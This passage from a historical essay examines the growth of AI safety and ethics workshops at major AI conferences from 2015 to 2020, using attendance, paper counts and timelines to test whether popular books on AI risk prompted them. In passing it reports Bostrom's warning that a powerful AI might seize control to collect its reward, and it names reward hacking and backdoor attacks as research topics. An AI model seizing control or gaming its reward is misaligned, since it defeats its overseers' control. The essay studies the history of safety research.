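The 2015 figure comes from Krakovna, who wrote that attendance had almost doubled in a year. The ICML and IJCAI figures for 2019 are from AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019). AI Index (2019) expected 13,500 people at NeurIPS that year, 41 per cent more than in 2018, which implies about 9,600 for 2018. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS proves machine learning at scale is hard* (2019) gives a 2019 total of 13,000. AAAI was growing by around 30 per cent a year.

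The AI Index's 2018 edition puts NeurIPS attendance at 4.8 times its 2012 level, and the 2019 edition puts it at more than eight times. These figures seem to conflict, because one year's growth of 41 per cent would raise 4.8 only to 6.8. The 2018 edition probably used the 2017 attendance, since it came out in the same month as the 2018 conference. If the 8,000 people in 2017 were 4.8 times the 2012 attendance, about 1,670 people came in 2012, and the 2019 edition's figure of 13,500 is 8.1 times that.

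Attendance figures for 2020 are not comparable with earlier ones. According to AI Index (2021), AAAI was the only major AI conference to meet in person that year, and total attendance at nine conferences almost doubled as most moved online. One robotics conference let people watch its sessions for up to three months and counted them as attendees. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026), which republishes the series, also warns about comparing online and in-person years.

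### From the conference to the room

Total conference attendance is a poor guide to the size of any one workshop, because many workshops ran at the same time. NIPS held 28 workshops on the Friday of the Barcelona reliability workshop. If all of the conference's nearly 6,000 attendees had gone to one that day, the average would have been about 210 per workshop. The reliability workshop could have drawn half or twice as many, and participants could move between rooms during the day.

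Growth in total conference attendance can also make a subject look more popular than it is. AI Impacts calculated in *AI conference attendance* (2019) that attendance at six large AI conferences grew by an average of 21 per cent a year from 2011 to 2018, to 27,396 people. Attendance at NeurIPS more than tripled between 2015 and 2019. A safety workshop that attracted the same fraction of NeurIPS participants in both years would also have more than tripled in attendance, even if the average participant was no more interested in safety.

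The totals do not fully measure demand either. Organisers told the AI Index that they booked venues more than a year ahead, so places were often limited. According to VentureBeat, the 9,000 tickets for NeurIPS 2018 sold out in 12 minutes, and the organisers introduced a lottery the next year. A researcher who wanted to attend a safety workshop might have been unable to get into the conference.

There is little evidence of attendance at individual workshops. Albrecht and colleagues give AAAI's usual range for 2016 as 25 to 65 participants, but this was not a strict limit. Barash, Castillo-Effen and colleagues (2019) report that a workshop on dialogue systems in the 2019 programme had about 80 advance registrations, and that more people joined on the day. They give no number for SafeAI, and they describe the workshop on dependable and secure machine learning only as "well-attended" and lively.

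In their summary of the 2015 conference in Austin, Koenig and colleagues also give no attendance figure for the ethics workshop, though they count the 12 mentors and 45 students at a breakfast for women in AI. Krakovna recalled that several popular workshops at the conference in Montreal were standing room only, and that she arrived half an hour early for one on deep reinforcement learning to claim a spot on the floor. She called the symposium on the effects of machine learning a highlight of the conference, but did not say how full it was.

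Organisers of the safety workshops could have counted participants, as the annual Women in Machine Learning workshop did. That workshop, which often meets alongside NeurIPS, gave its registration figures to the AI Index, which reported that participation was 600 per cent higher in 2018 than in 2014. Its board put attendance in the hundreds. AIES had over 300 registrations in 2018, but its subject was too broad for this figure to show how many people would have attended a workshop on the control of advanced AI.

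### Shares of the workshop programme

Lists of workshops are more reliable for comparison. The magazine reports by Albrecht and colleagues list sixteen AAAI workshops for 2015 and fifteen for 2016. The abstract of *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence* gives a total of fifteen but lists sixteen, so sixteen is the right number for 2019. The NIPS 2016 workshop book lists 50, counting each two-day workshop once.

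The narrow count below includes only the workshops in the first table. The broad count adds every workshop with security, dependability, privacy or interpretability in its title, whether or not its organisers considered it safety research.

| Conference | All workshops | Narrow count | Share | Broad count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI 2015 | 16 | 1 | 6% | 1 | 6% |
| AAAI 2016 | 15 | 1 | 7% | 2 | 13% |
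| AAAI 2019 | 16 | 1 | 6% | 4 | 25% |
| NIPS 2016 | 50 | 1 | 2% | 3 | 6% |

On the narrow count, neither the number nor the share of safety workshops rose at AAAI. On the broad count, the share quadrupled between 2015 and 2019, because AAAI added workshops on cybersecurity, on dependable and secure machine learning, and on interpreting neural networks. The numbers are small enough that one extra workshop changes the share by about six percentage points. The 2019 cybersecurity workshop emphasised attacks on learning systems, a subject that papers at SafeAI also covered. Its organisers had a practical reason to include these attacks, since companies were already using learning systems to detect malicious software.

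The number of workshops is also a rough measure of interest, because chairs want a variety of topics and may still give a subject one workshop when it becomes ten times as popular. Growth is then more likely to show in the number of papers, or in a separate meeting such as AIES, which took place alongside AAAI in 2019 and 2020. The next table compares both with AAAI's main programme.

| | 2015 | 2019 | 2020 |
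|---|---|---|---|
| Papers at the ethics or safety workshop | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Papers at AIES | Not yet founded | 69 | 71 |
| Papers in AAAI's main programme | 539 | 1,150 | 1,559 |
| Workshop papers per 100 in the main programme | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Workshop and AIES papers per 100 in the main programme | 2.6 | 7.9 | 6.5 |

The workshop accepted more papers but shrank relative to the conference. With AIES included, the number of papers rose about sevenfold, from 14 to 101, while the main programme nearly tripled. Research on ethics and safety therefore grew faster than AAAI as a whole, but most of the growth was at AIES, where few papers were about alignment and control.

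### Counting words in titles

Another way to measure interest is to search the papers in the main programmes for keywords. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, searched the titles of 110,108 papers from six conferences and a range of computing journals. They used 28 ethics keywords, including "moral", "privacy", "security", "unemployment" and "fooling". They dropped "control", because roboticists use it for ordinary control systems, and "social", because it mostly turned up in "social networks". They then read the remaining matches and removed those unrelated to ethics.

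Their counts for the first three years of the workshops are below. The percentages in brackets are average matches per 100 titles.

| Year | AAAI | IJCAI | NIPS | ICML | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3 (0.4%) | 7 (1.0%) | 1 (0.2%) | 2 (0.7%) | 13 |
| 2016 | 12 (1.7%) | 3 (0.4%) | 3 (0.5%) | 0 | 18 |
| 2017 | 8 (1.0%) | 9 (1.1%) | 3 (0.4%) | 3 (0.7%) | 23 |

The total rose by more than three-quarters in two years, but the conferences were growing too. NIPS went from 407 papers to 681, according to *Has ACL Lost Its Crown*. AAAI's highest rate in the table was in 2016, but its rate had been at least as high before the workshops began, at 1.7 per cent in 2008 and 1.9 per cent in 2011. Prates and colleagues saw growing interest in ethics at AAAI and IJCAI over the longer term, but found the evidence from NIPS and ICML inconclusive. AI Index (2021) reported that titles with ethics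 keywords had become more common since 2015 but were still few on average.

Most papers that discuss ethics probably do not mention it in the title. Among papers with searchable abstracts, Prates and colleagues found that when an abstract contained an ethics keyword, the title also contained it only 11.5 per cent of the time. For their other keywords, such as "planning" and "neural network", the figure was 8.7 per cent. They concluded that a search of titles understates ethics less than it understates other subjects, so the gap between ethics and other subjects would be even wider in abstracts. However, they also report that searching abstracts hardly changed the frequency of ethics keywords at AAAI and NIPS. These results are hard to reconcile, because if only about one in nine ethics keywords found in abstracts also appears in the title, abstracts should contain far more matches than titles.

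The choice of keywords is a bigger problem for AI safety, because the list does not include "safety", "alignment", "robustness", "fairness" or "interpretability". *Corrigibility*, *The Off-Switch Game*, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and "Conservative Agency" would all have scored zero, as would the prize-winning SafeAI paper on backdoor attacks. A paper on encrypting data, however, could count as ethics because of the word "privacy". A longer list would find more of the safety papers but also more false matches. "Robustness", for example, had a technical meaning in statistics long before people were concerned about AI.

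Prates and colleagues also left out workshops, and acknowledged that readers might object to this. They replied that they were studying the main programmes, where they found little attention to ethics, and suggested that the leading conferences might create dedicated tracks for it. Their figures are therefore compatible with an active series of workshops. A researcher who could present a paper on the shutdown problem at a workshop in Austin might never have submitted it to the main programme.

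*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), a comparison of AI ethics in China and the European Union, counts events instead of words. It lists five workshops and two tutorials for 2019, at conferences including some on computer vision and language. Both tutorials were about fairness, as were two workshops at a computer vision conference. The same work notes that in 2020 NeurIPS introduced a subject heading for "AI Safety; Fairness and Accountability; Privacy". Authors could now classify their own papers, which avoids the guesswork of a keyword search. But a count under that heading would still combine research on keeping advanced AI under control with research on biased lending decisions.

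## Did the workshops follow the books?

The five books on AI risk came out between July 2014 and October 2020, and some of the workshops may have been a response to them. Publication dates can only rule out a book that appeared too late to have prompted a particular workshop. Showing that a book did prompt one requires more direct evidence, such as a citation, an invitation to its author or an organiser's account of their motives.

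### The authors as speakers

Three of the five authors spoke at the four conferences in these years. The last column of the table compares the date of each talk with the first publication of the speaker's book.

| Speaker | Event | Role | Title | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | NIPS, Montreal, 10 December 2015 | Symposium talk and panel | – | 17 months after |
| Bostrom | AAAI, Phoenix, 12–17 February 2016 | Keynote | – | 19 months after |
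| Tegmark | AAAI workshop, Phoenix, 13 February 2016 | Introduction to the grant holders' session | – | 18 months before |
| Tegmark | IJCAI, Stockholm, 18 July 2018 | Invited talk | "Intelligible Intelligence & Beneficial Intelligence" | 11 months after |
| Russell | AAAI workshop, Phoenix, 13 February 2016 | Grant holder's talk | "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning" | 44 months before |
| Russell | IJCAI, Melbourne, 22 August 2017 | Keynote | "Provably beneficial AI" | 25 months before |
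| Russell | AAAI, New York, 12 February 2020 | Invited talk | "How Not to Destroy the World with AI" | 4 months after |

The two workshop entries come from the Future of Life Institute's provisional schedule, so they show what the organisers planned. Neither Toby Ord nor Brian Christian appears on IJCAI's lists of invited speakers for 2017 and 2018 or on AAAI's for 2020. When Ord's book came out, 21 of the period's 24 conferences were over.

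A photograph removes most of the doubt about whether Bostrom was in Montreal. Cambridge Semantics, a software company where the panelist Richard Mallah also worked, posted a picture of the symposium's last panel on its blog. The caption names Bostrom, Andrew Ng and Cynthia Dwork.

Two months later Bostrom gave a keynote at AAAI, where most of the more than a thousand attendees wrote code or proved theorems. The technology site TechRepublic covered it in *Evolution to AI will be more radical than ape-to-human, says Nick Bostrom* (2016). He divided the future into a short term (driverless cars), a long term (robot companions) and a "deep future" that might include a cure for ageing and copying human minds into computers. He warned that a sufficiently powerful robot might seize control to collect its reward, an extreme form of reward hacking.

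The response was mixed. Vincent Conitzer saw nothing wrong with a fresh perspective. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, complained on Twitter that "we run code while Bostrom runs arguments". Several people asked why Bostrom did not concentrate on a world in which people and machines coexist. He agreed that this would be ideal, but would not make a plan that assumed it.

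Bostrom told TechRepublic that he was surprised by how well AAAI's members had received him, and that they would have been less welcoming a few years earlier. This is weak evidence that *Superintelligence* had changed minds, because an invited speaker hears mostly from people who liked the talk, and Bart Selman had attributed a similar change of mood mainly to progress in machine perception. The invitation is better evidence, because AAAI seldom gave keynotes to philosophers and probably would not have invited Bostrom if he had not written a bestseller about AI. The book very likely did change the main conference programme, but Toby Walsh's workshop was already in its second year.

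IJCAI had more than one reason to invite Max Tegmark in 2018. His biography in the programme mentions *Life 3.0*, his AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his presidency of the Future of Life Institute. He had published a paper at the Austin workshop 31 months before the book came out. The day before Tegmark's talk, the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon gave an invited talk on the Moral Machine, so invited speakers on ethics did not need to have written a popular book about AI.

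Stuart Russell's case is the most informative because he gave much the same talk before and after his book. In Melbourne in 2017, he gave the opening keynote at IJCAI, with no other session scheduled at the same time. In his abstract, he acknowledged that some mainstream AI researchers dismissed long-term risks. He called for "a fundamental reorientation of the field" and proposed building systems that are explicitly uncertain about what the people they serve want, which was the thesis of *Human Compatible* two years later. In New York in 2020, he again answered colleagues who dismissed the problem, and again proposed redefining AI around provable benefit to people. The book gave him a wider public, but he had already reached this audience before it came out. He was also the co-author of the standard AI textbook, which made him an easy choice for a keynote.

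The rest of the Melbourne programme shows that the subject had already moved beyond workshops. On the afternoon of Russell's keynote, Walsh and two others discussed whether autonomy was a "current opportunity or future threat". Ugo Pagallo, who had spoken at the New York ethics workshop a year earlier, gave an invited talk on legal responsibility for autonomous systems. The *Proceedings of the Twenty-Sixth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) has a separate track on AI and autonomy. The conference closed on 25 August, four days before *Life 3.0* went on sale in the United States.

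### Deadlines instead of event dates

The timetable in Wong's call for proposals shows that the Austin workshop is unlikely to have been a response to *Superintelligence*, although it took place almost seven months after the book appeared in Britain.

| Step | Date | Days from British publication (3 July 2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop proposals due | 1 June 2014 | 32 before |
| Decisions sent to organisers | 1 July 2014 | 2 before |
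| Workshops' own calls for papers due | 18 July 2014 | 15 after |
| Papers due | 14 October 2014 | 103 after |

If Walsh kept to the timetable, he proposed the workshop a month before the book went on sale. AAAI did not publish the proposal, so he may have submitted it late, or he may have seen an advance copy of the book. But the workshop can be explained without either possibility, because that year's chairs particularly encouraged interdisciplinary proposals, including ones with organisers from outside AI, and ethics was an obvious topic.

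*Superintelligence* could still have influenced the papers, because authors had more than three months after its publication to write them. It did influence at least one, since *Corrigibility* contains two of Bostrom's terms.

The next table makes the same comparison for all twelve events in the series up to February 2020. It gives the time since the most recent of the five books was published, first as of the event and then as of the proposal deadline. "About" means the deadline was estimated from the same conference's lead time in the nearest year with a known deadline.

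| Event | Months since last book, at the event | Months since last book, at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI, Austin, January 2015 | 6.8 (*Superintelligence*) | No book yet |
| NIPS, Montreal, December 2015 | 17.2 (*Superintelligence*) | 11.9 (*Superintelligence*) |
| AAAI, Phoenix, February 2016 | 19.3 (*Superintelligence*) | About 11.5 (*Superintelligence*) |
| ICML, New York, June 2016 | 23.7 (*Superintelligence*) | 19.3 (*Superintelligence*) |
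| IJCAI, New York, July 2016 | 24.2 (*Superintelligence*) | 16.0 (*Superintelligence*) |
| NIPS, Barcelona, December 2016 | 29.2 (*Superintelligence*) | 24.5 (*Superintelligence*) |
| AAAI, San Francisco, February 2017 | 31.0 (*Superintelligence*) | About 23 (*Superintelligence*) |
| ICML, Sydney, August 2017 | 37.3 (*Superintelligence*) | About 33 (*Superintelligence*) |
| NIPS, Long Beach, December 2017 | 3.3 (*Life 3.0*) | About 36.5 (*Superintelligence*) |
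| AAAI, Honolulu, January 2019 | 16.9 (*Life 3.0*) | About 9 (*Life 3.0*) |
| IJCAI, Macao, August 2019 | 23.4 (*Life 3.0*) | 16.6 (*Life 3.0*) |
| AAAI, New York, February 2020 | 4.0 (*Human Compatible*) | About 21.5 (*Life 3.0*) |

The workshops in Austin, Long Beach and New York (2020) were held within a year after a book was published. Three different workshops, in Montreal, Phoenix and Honolulu, had deadlines within a year after a book. Anyone who compares publication dates with event dates will therefore suspect the wrong workshops of following the books.

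The timing is most misleading for the Long Beach workshop "Aligned Artificial Intelligence", which met 102 days after *Life 3.0* came out. Its organisers probably applied in July, some six weeks before the book's publication. The timing of the AIES conference's announcement, only 22 days after *Life 3.0*, is also misleading, because two professional societies can hardly have agreed on a joint conference in three weeks.

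Of the three remaining workshops, Honolulu is a weak candidate because its organisers took most of their topics from a safety engineering workshop, and the topics they added, such as corrigibility, were older than *Life 3.0*. Montreal and Phoenix are more plausible, though both only just fall within the year and the Phoenix deadline is an estimate.

### How often dates coincide by chance

The four conferences held 24 editions for the years 2015 to 2020, if IJCAI's delayed 2020 conference counts as one of them. Ten of these opened within twelve months after one of the five books:

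- after *Superintelligence*: AAAI 2015;
- after *Life 3.0*: NIPS 2017, and AAAI, ICML and IJCAI 2018;
- after *Human Compatible* or one of the two books of 2020: NeurIPS 2019, and all four conferences of 2020.

The total is sensitive to small changes. ICML 2015 opened on 6 July 2015, three days too late to count. Using the American publication date for *Superintelligence* would include both ICML 2015 and IJCAI 2015 and make the total twelve. Allowing two years after each book instead of one would cover almost four-fifths of the six-year period, so a workshop on any subject would probably pass the test.

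Each of the twelve events in the series belonged to a different edition, so the editions divide neatly.

| | Editions | With an event in the series | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened within a year after a book | 10 | 3 (30%) | 7 |
| Opened at another time | 14 | 9 (64%) | 5 |

If the books had prompted the workshops quickly, the first percentage should be the higher one. It is less than half the second. Had organisers picked twelve of the 24 editions at random, an average of 12 × 10/24 = 5 would have fallen within a year after a book. The chance of three or fewer is

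> Σ C(10, k) × C(14, 12 − k) / C(24, 12), for k = 0 to 3, or about 0.11

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. A shortfall of this size is therefore unremarkable, and it would be wrong to conclude that books discouraged workshops. The calculation also treats the editions as independent, although an organiser who has run one workshop is more likely to run another.

The figures also depend on which events are counted. If AIES 2018, which met alongside AAAI, and the delayed AISafety workshop are both included, the figures become five out of ten and nine out of fourteen, and the first percentage is still lower. On any of these counts, the workshops do not cluster in the year after a book.

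### Traces of the books

A book's influence can also be gradual, and then it will not show up in the dates. The workshops' papers and calls for papers contain some traces of *Superintelligence*, but hardly any traces of the other four books.

Miles Brundage is the clearest example of a reader who became a workshop author. Brundage (2015) reviewed *Superintelligence* in *Futures* and called it more up to date, clear, rigorous and comprehensive than anything before it on long-term AI risk. In February 2016 he presented a paper on modelling progress in AI at the Phoenix workshop. But he also wrote in the review that earlier work on the subject had mostly appeared in conference papers, edited volumes and books by journalists, and his example of a conference paper dates from 2008. So he saw the book as the best statement of a discussion that researchers had already begun at conferences.

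Other authors at the workshops argued with the book. Wolfhart Totschnig objected to its treatment of superintelligence as a problem of control, and Shane Legg wanted researchers to turn its thought experiments into formal problems. These are signs that the book influenced what people discussed, but they do not show that there would have been no meeting without it.

Titles and calls for papers are weaker evidence. Of the eleven papers that dblp lists for Phoenix, only one, on playing games "across the superintelligence divide", uses Bostrom's word "superintelligence" in its title. The call for the same workshop invited papers on "AI as a threat to or saviour for humanity", a phrase that might have come from reading Bostrom or from reading newspapers in 2015. NeurIPS's announcement of the Montreal symposium attributes the event to growing public interest in machine learning and names no book.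 Counting how many of the papers cite the books would be a fairer test than titles, although authors also cite well-known books out of courtesy.

### Grants and sponsorship

Funding, rather than the books, may explain the workshops, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) supplied much of it. Its grant holders filled the afternoon in Phoenix, and it co-sponsored the Montreal symposium. The *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) reports $3.3 million in donations to projects in 2016. In its opening message, the institute's president, Tegmark, wrote that it was delighted "to have helped the beneficial-AI movement go mainstream". He was writing for donors, so he had a reason to say their money had been effective, and his book *Life 3.0* was due out three months later.

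Sponsorship better explains the form some events took than why they were held. Without the grants, the Phoenix workshop would have lacked about a dozen speakers, but Walsh had already run a workshop in Austin without a session for grant holders. Two of the three calls for the reliability workshops list no sponsor. The conference gave each accepted workshop a room and the organisers worked unpaid, so starting a workshop mainly took their time.

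This explanation also involves the books. Elon Musk, whose donation paid for the grants, had read *Superintelligence* and became convinced that AI was a threat. The Future of Life Institute had a connection with Bostrom from its first year. Its page *Nick Bostrom* (2014) is about his talk on the book at Harvard on 4 September 2014, the day after its American publication. If the book helped persuade Musk to donate, it contributed to the afternoon in Phoenix. How much it contributed is impossible to say, since Musk had also invested in DeepMind and had other sources of information about AI.

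### Technical agendas and a growing field

Researchers also needed something to present, and in 2014 and 2015 several of them wrote lists of open problems that a computer scientist could work on without accepting Bostrom's forecasts. *Corrigibility* is one example. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) set out a much broader list in AAAI's magazine. Russell and Tegmark later wrote books in the series, so in both cases the technical agenda came before the popular account.

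The research agendas explain the content of the workshops better than their timing. Interruptibility, side effects and reward hacking recur in calls and papers from 2015 to 2020, and each came with a problem small enough for a workshop paper. But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, appeared too late to prompt the first reliability workshop, and some of MIRI's topics had been available for years before anyone proposed a workshop on them. Many of the same people, including Jacob Steinhardt, wrote both the agendas and the workshop proposals, so it is hard to say that one caused the other.

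The growth of the field made workshops easier to organize, because a larger conference has more people with any given interest. Russell and colleagues pointed to recent successes in speech recognition, image classification and driverless vehicles. Once learning systems were being used in cars, safety engineers had a professional reason to come to AI conferences, whether or not they had read a book about superintelligence. This is probably the best single explanation for SafeAI and AISafety, which a safety engineering group helped to start.

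But growth alone would have produced more workshops on every subject. It does not explain why Walsh chose ethics in 2014 rather than something closer to his own technical work. By the narrow count, safety workshops also made up no larger a share of AAAI's programme in 2019 than in 2015. Growth therefore explains the numbers of papers and people in later years better than it explains the decision to start the workshops.

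### Researchers' answer to public alarm

The organisers' own words most often suggest that they were motivated instead by concern about who should speak for the field in public. Michael Wooldridge chaired a discussion of this question at IJCAI in July 2015, and *Who Speaks for AI?* (Eaton, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015) collected ten short statements on it that December. Several contributors organised workshops in the series or helped found AIES.

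Wooldridge wrote that he had spent 25 years joking over coffee about silly reports on AI, but that public figures with impeccable scientific credentials were now calling AI an imminent threat to humanity's existence, in language previously reserved for nuclear weapons. He did not believe this himself, but he worried that the debate was going on without the people who knew what AI could do, and he called the silence of the professional societies "deafening". Proposals for the 2016 IJCAI workshops were due on 3 November 2015, a month before his statement appeared. The four organisers of the ethics workshop in New York, including Wooldridge, made the same complaint in their announcement.

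Other contributors were just as direct about what conferences should do. Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, thought the association had a responsibility to organise debates and workshops on contentious questions such as military AI. He also mentioned an article he had written with Eric Horvitz to put long-term fears into perspective and draw attention to more immediate problems. Six months later he helped run the first workshop on reliable machine learning. Francesca Rossi wanted AAAI and IJCAI to provide a regular venue for discussing ethics and the effects of AI on society, and noted that both had made a significant start in 2015. She became one of the first programme chairs of AIES.

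Subbarao Kambhampati, the programme chair of IJCAI 2016, disagreed with some of his colleagues about emphasis. He thought researchers had themselves encouraged the preoccupation with doom, for example by letting autonomous weapons dominate press coverage of IJCAI 2015. He and his committee chose "Human-Aware AI" as the next conference's theme to draw attention to the benefits of machines that work with people. Barbara Grosz noted that the concern was much older than the headlines, since Charles Rosen and Nils Nilsson had spoken in the 1970s about researchers' duty to think about jobs lost to automation.

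None of the ten statements mentions *Superintelligence* or Bostrom. Charles Isbell and Michael Littman blamed Hollywood. The omission is stronger evidence than the calls for papers, because the contributors explained at some length what worried them and could have named a book if they thought it responsible.

The statements have limits as evidence. Eaton and colleagues asked about public outreach, so the answers focus on the public, and people who defend their field's reputation may have other motives for starting a workshop. All ten statements also appeared after the Austin workshop. In his own statement, Walsh argues for more public engagement on economic, legal and ethical challenges, but he does not say why he had proposed a workshop eighteen months earlier.

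Alarm is also the most likely way that *Superintelligence* affected the workshops. The public argument started before the book, after Google bought DeepMind in early 2014. The book then gave the argument a respectable academic source, and Musk, who had read the book, publicized it by comparing AI research to summoning a demon. The researchers who agreed to speak up at that December's NIPS banquet were reacting to this argument, as were those who proposed the Montreal symposium. Bostrom's public standing lasted well beyond that. Two years after the book came out, Thornhill (2016), in *Artificial intelligence*, introduced him to *Financial Times* readers as a philosopher who saw AI as both the world's greatest opportunity and its greatest threat.

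If this account is right, the book helped to bring about the Montreal symposium, whose organisers left superintelligence off their list of main concerns. They wanted to change the discussion as much as to join it. Influence of this kind would not show up as agreement with the book or citations of it.

### From the workshops into the books

The later books mostly followed the workshops. Russell's main idea appeared at several conferences before it reached the general public.

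| Date | Russell's part |
|---|---|
| February 2016 | Planned speaker on value alignment in Phoenix, and one of seven editors of the workshop's papers |
| February 2017 | Co-author of *The Off-Switch Game* at the San Francisco workshop, and a panellist on value alignment |
| August 2017 | Keynote in Melbourne on systems that are uncertain about human objectives |
| October 2019 | *Human Compatible* |

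The workshop paper appeared in 2017 and the book in 2019, so the paper cannot be a response to the book, and its argument is central to the book's proposal. It is harder to show that Russell needed the workshops. He had a research group at Berkeley and access to any conference he liked, and there is no record of him changing the book because of an objection from a workshop audience. The workshops were probably one of several places where he and his students tried out their ideas on colleagues.

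Tegmark's case is similar, but the link is weaker. He took part in the Austin and Phoenix workshops well before *Life 3.0*, but the book also covers many other subjects. Christian, a writer, had to learn the technical material in *The Alignment Problem* from researchers, who by 2020 had been presenting such work at these conferences for five years. The workshops therefore probably had some influence on his book, though he could have found the same research in journals, main programmes and interviews.

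Bostrom's book came before the workshops, but he had ties to people who took part in them. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Stuart Armstrong, one of the Austin authors, worked, as did Ord. *Corrigibility* relied partly on work Bostrom had done before the book. A few small organisations were producing popular books, technical papers and grants at about the same time, so the books and workshops would have appeared close together even if neither had caused the other.
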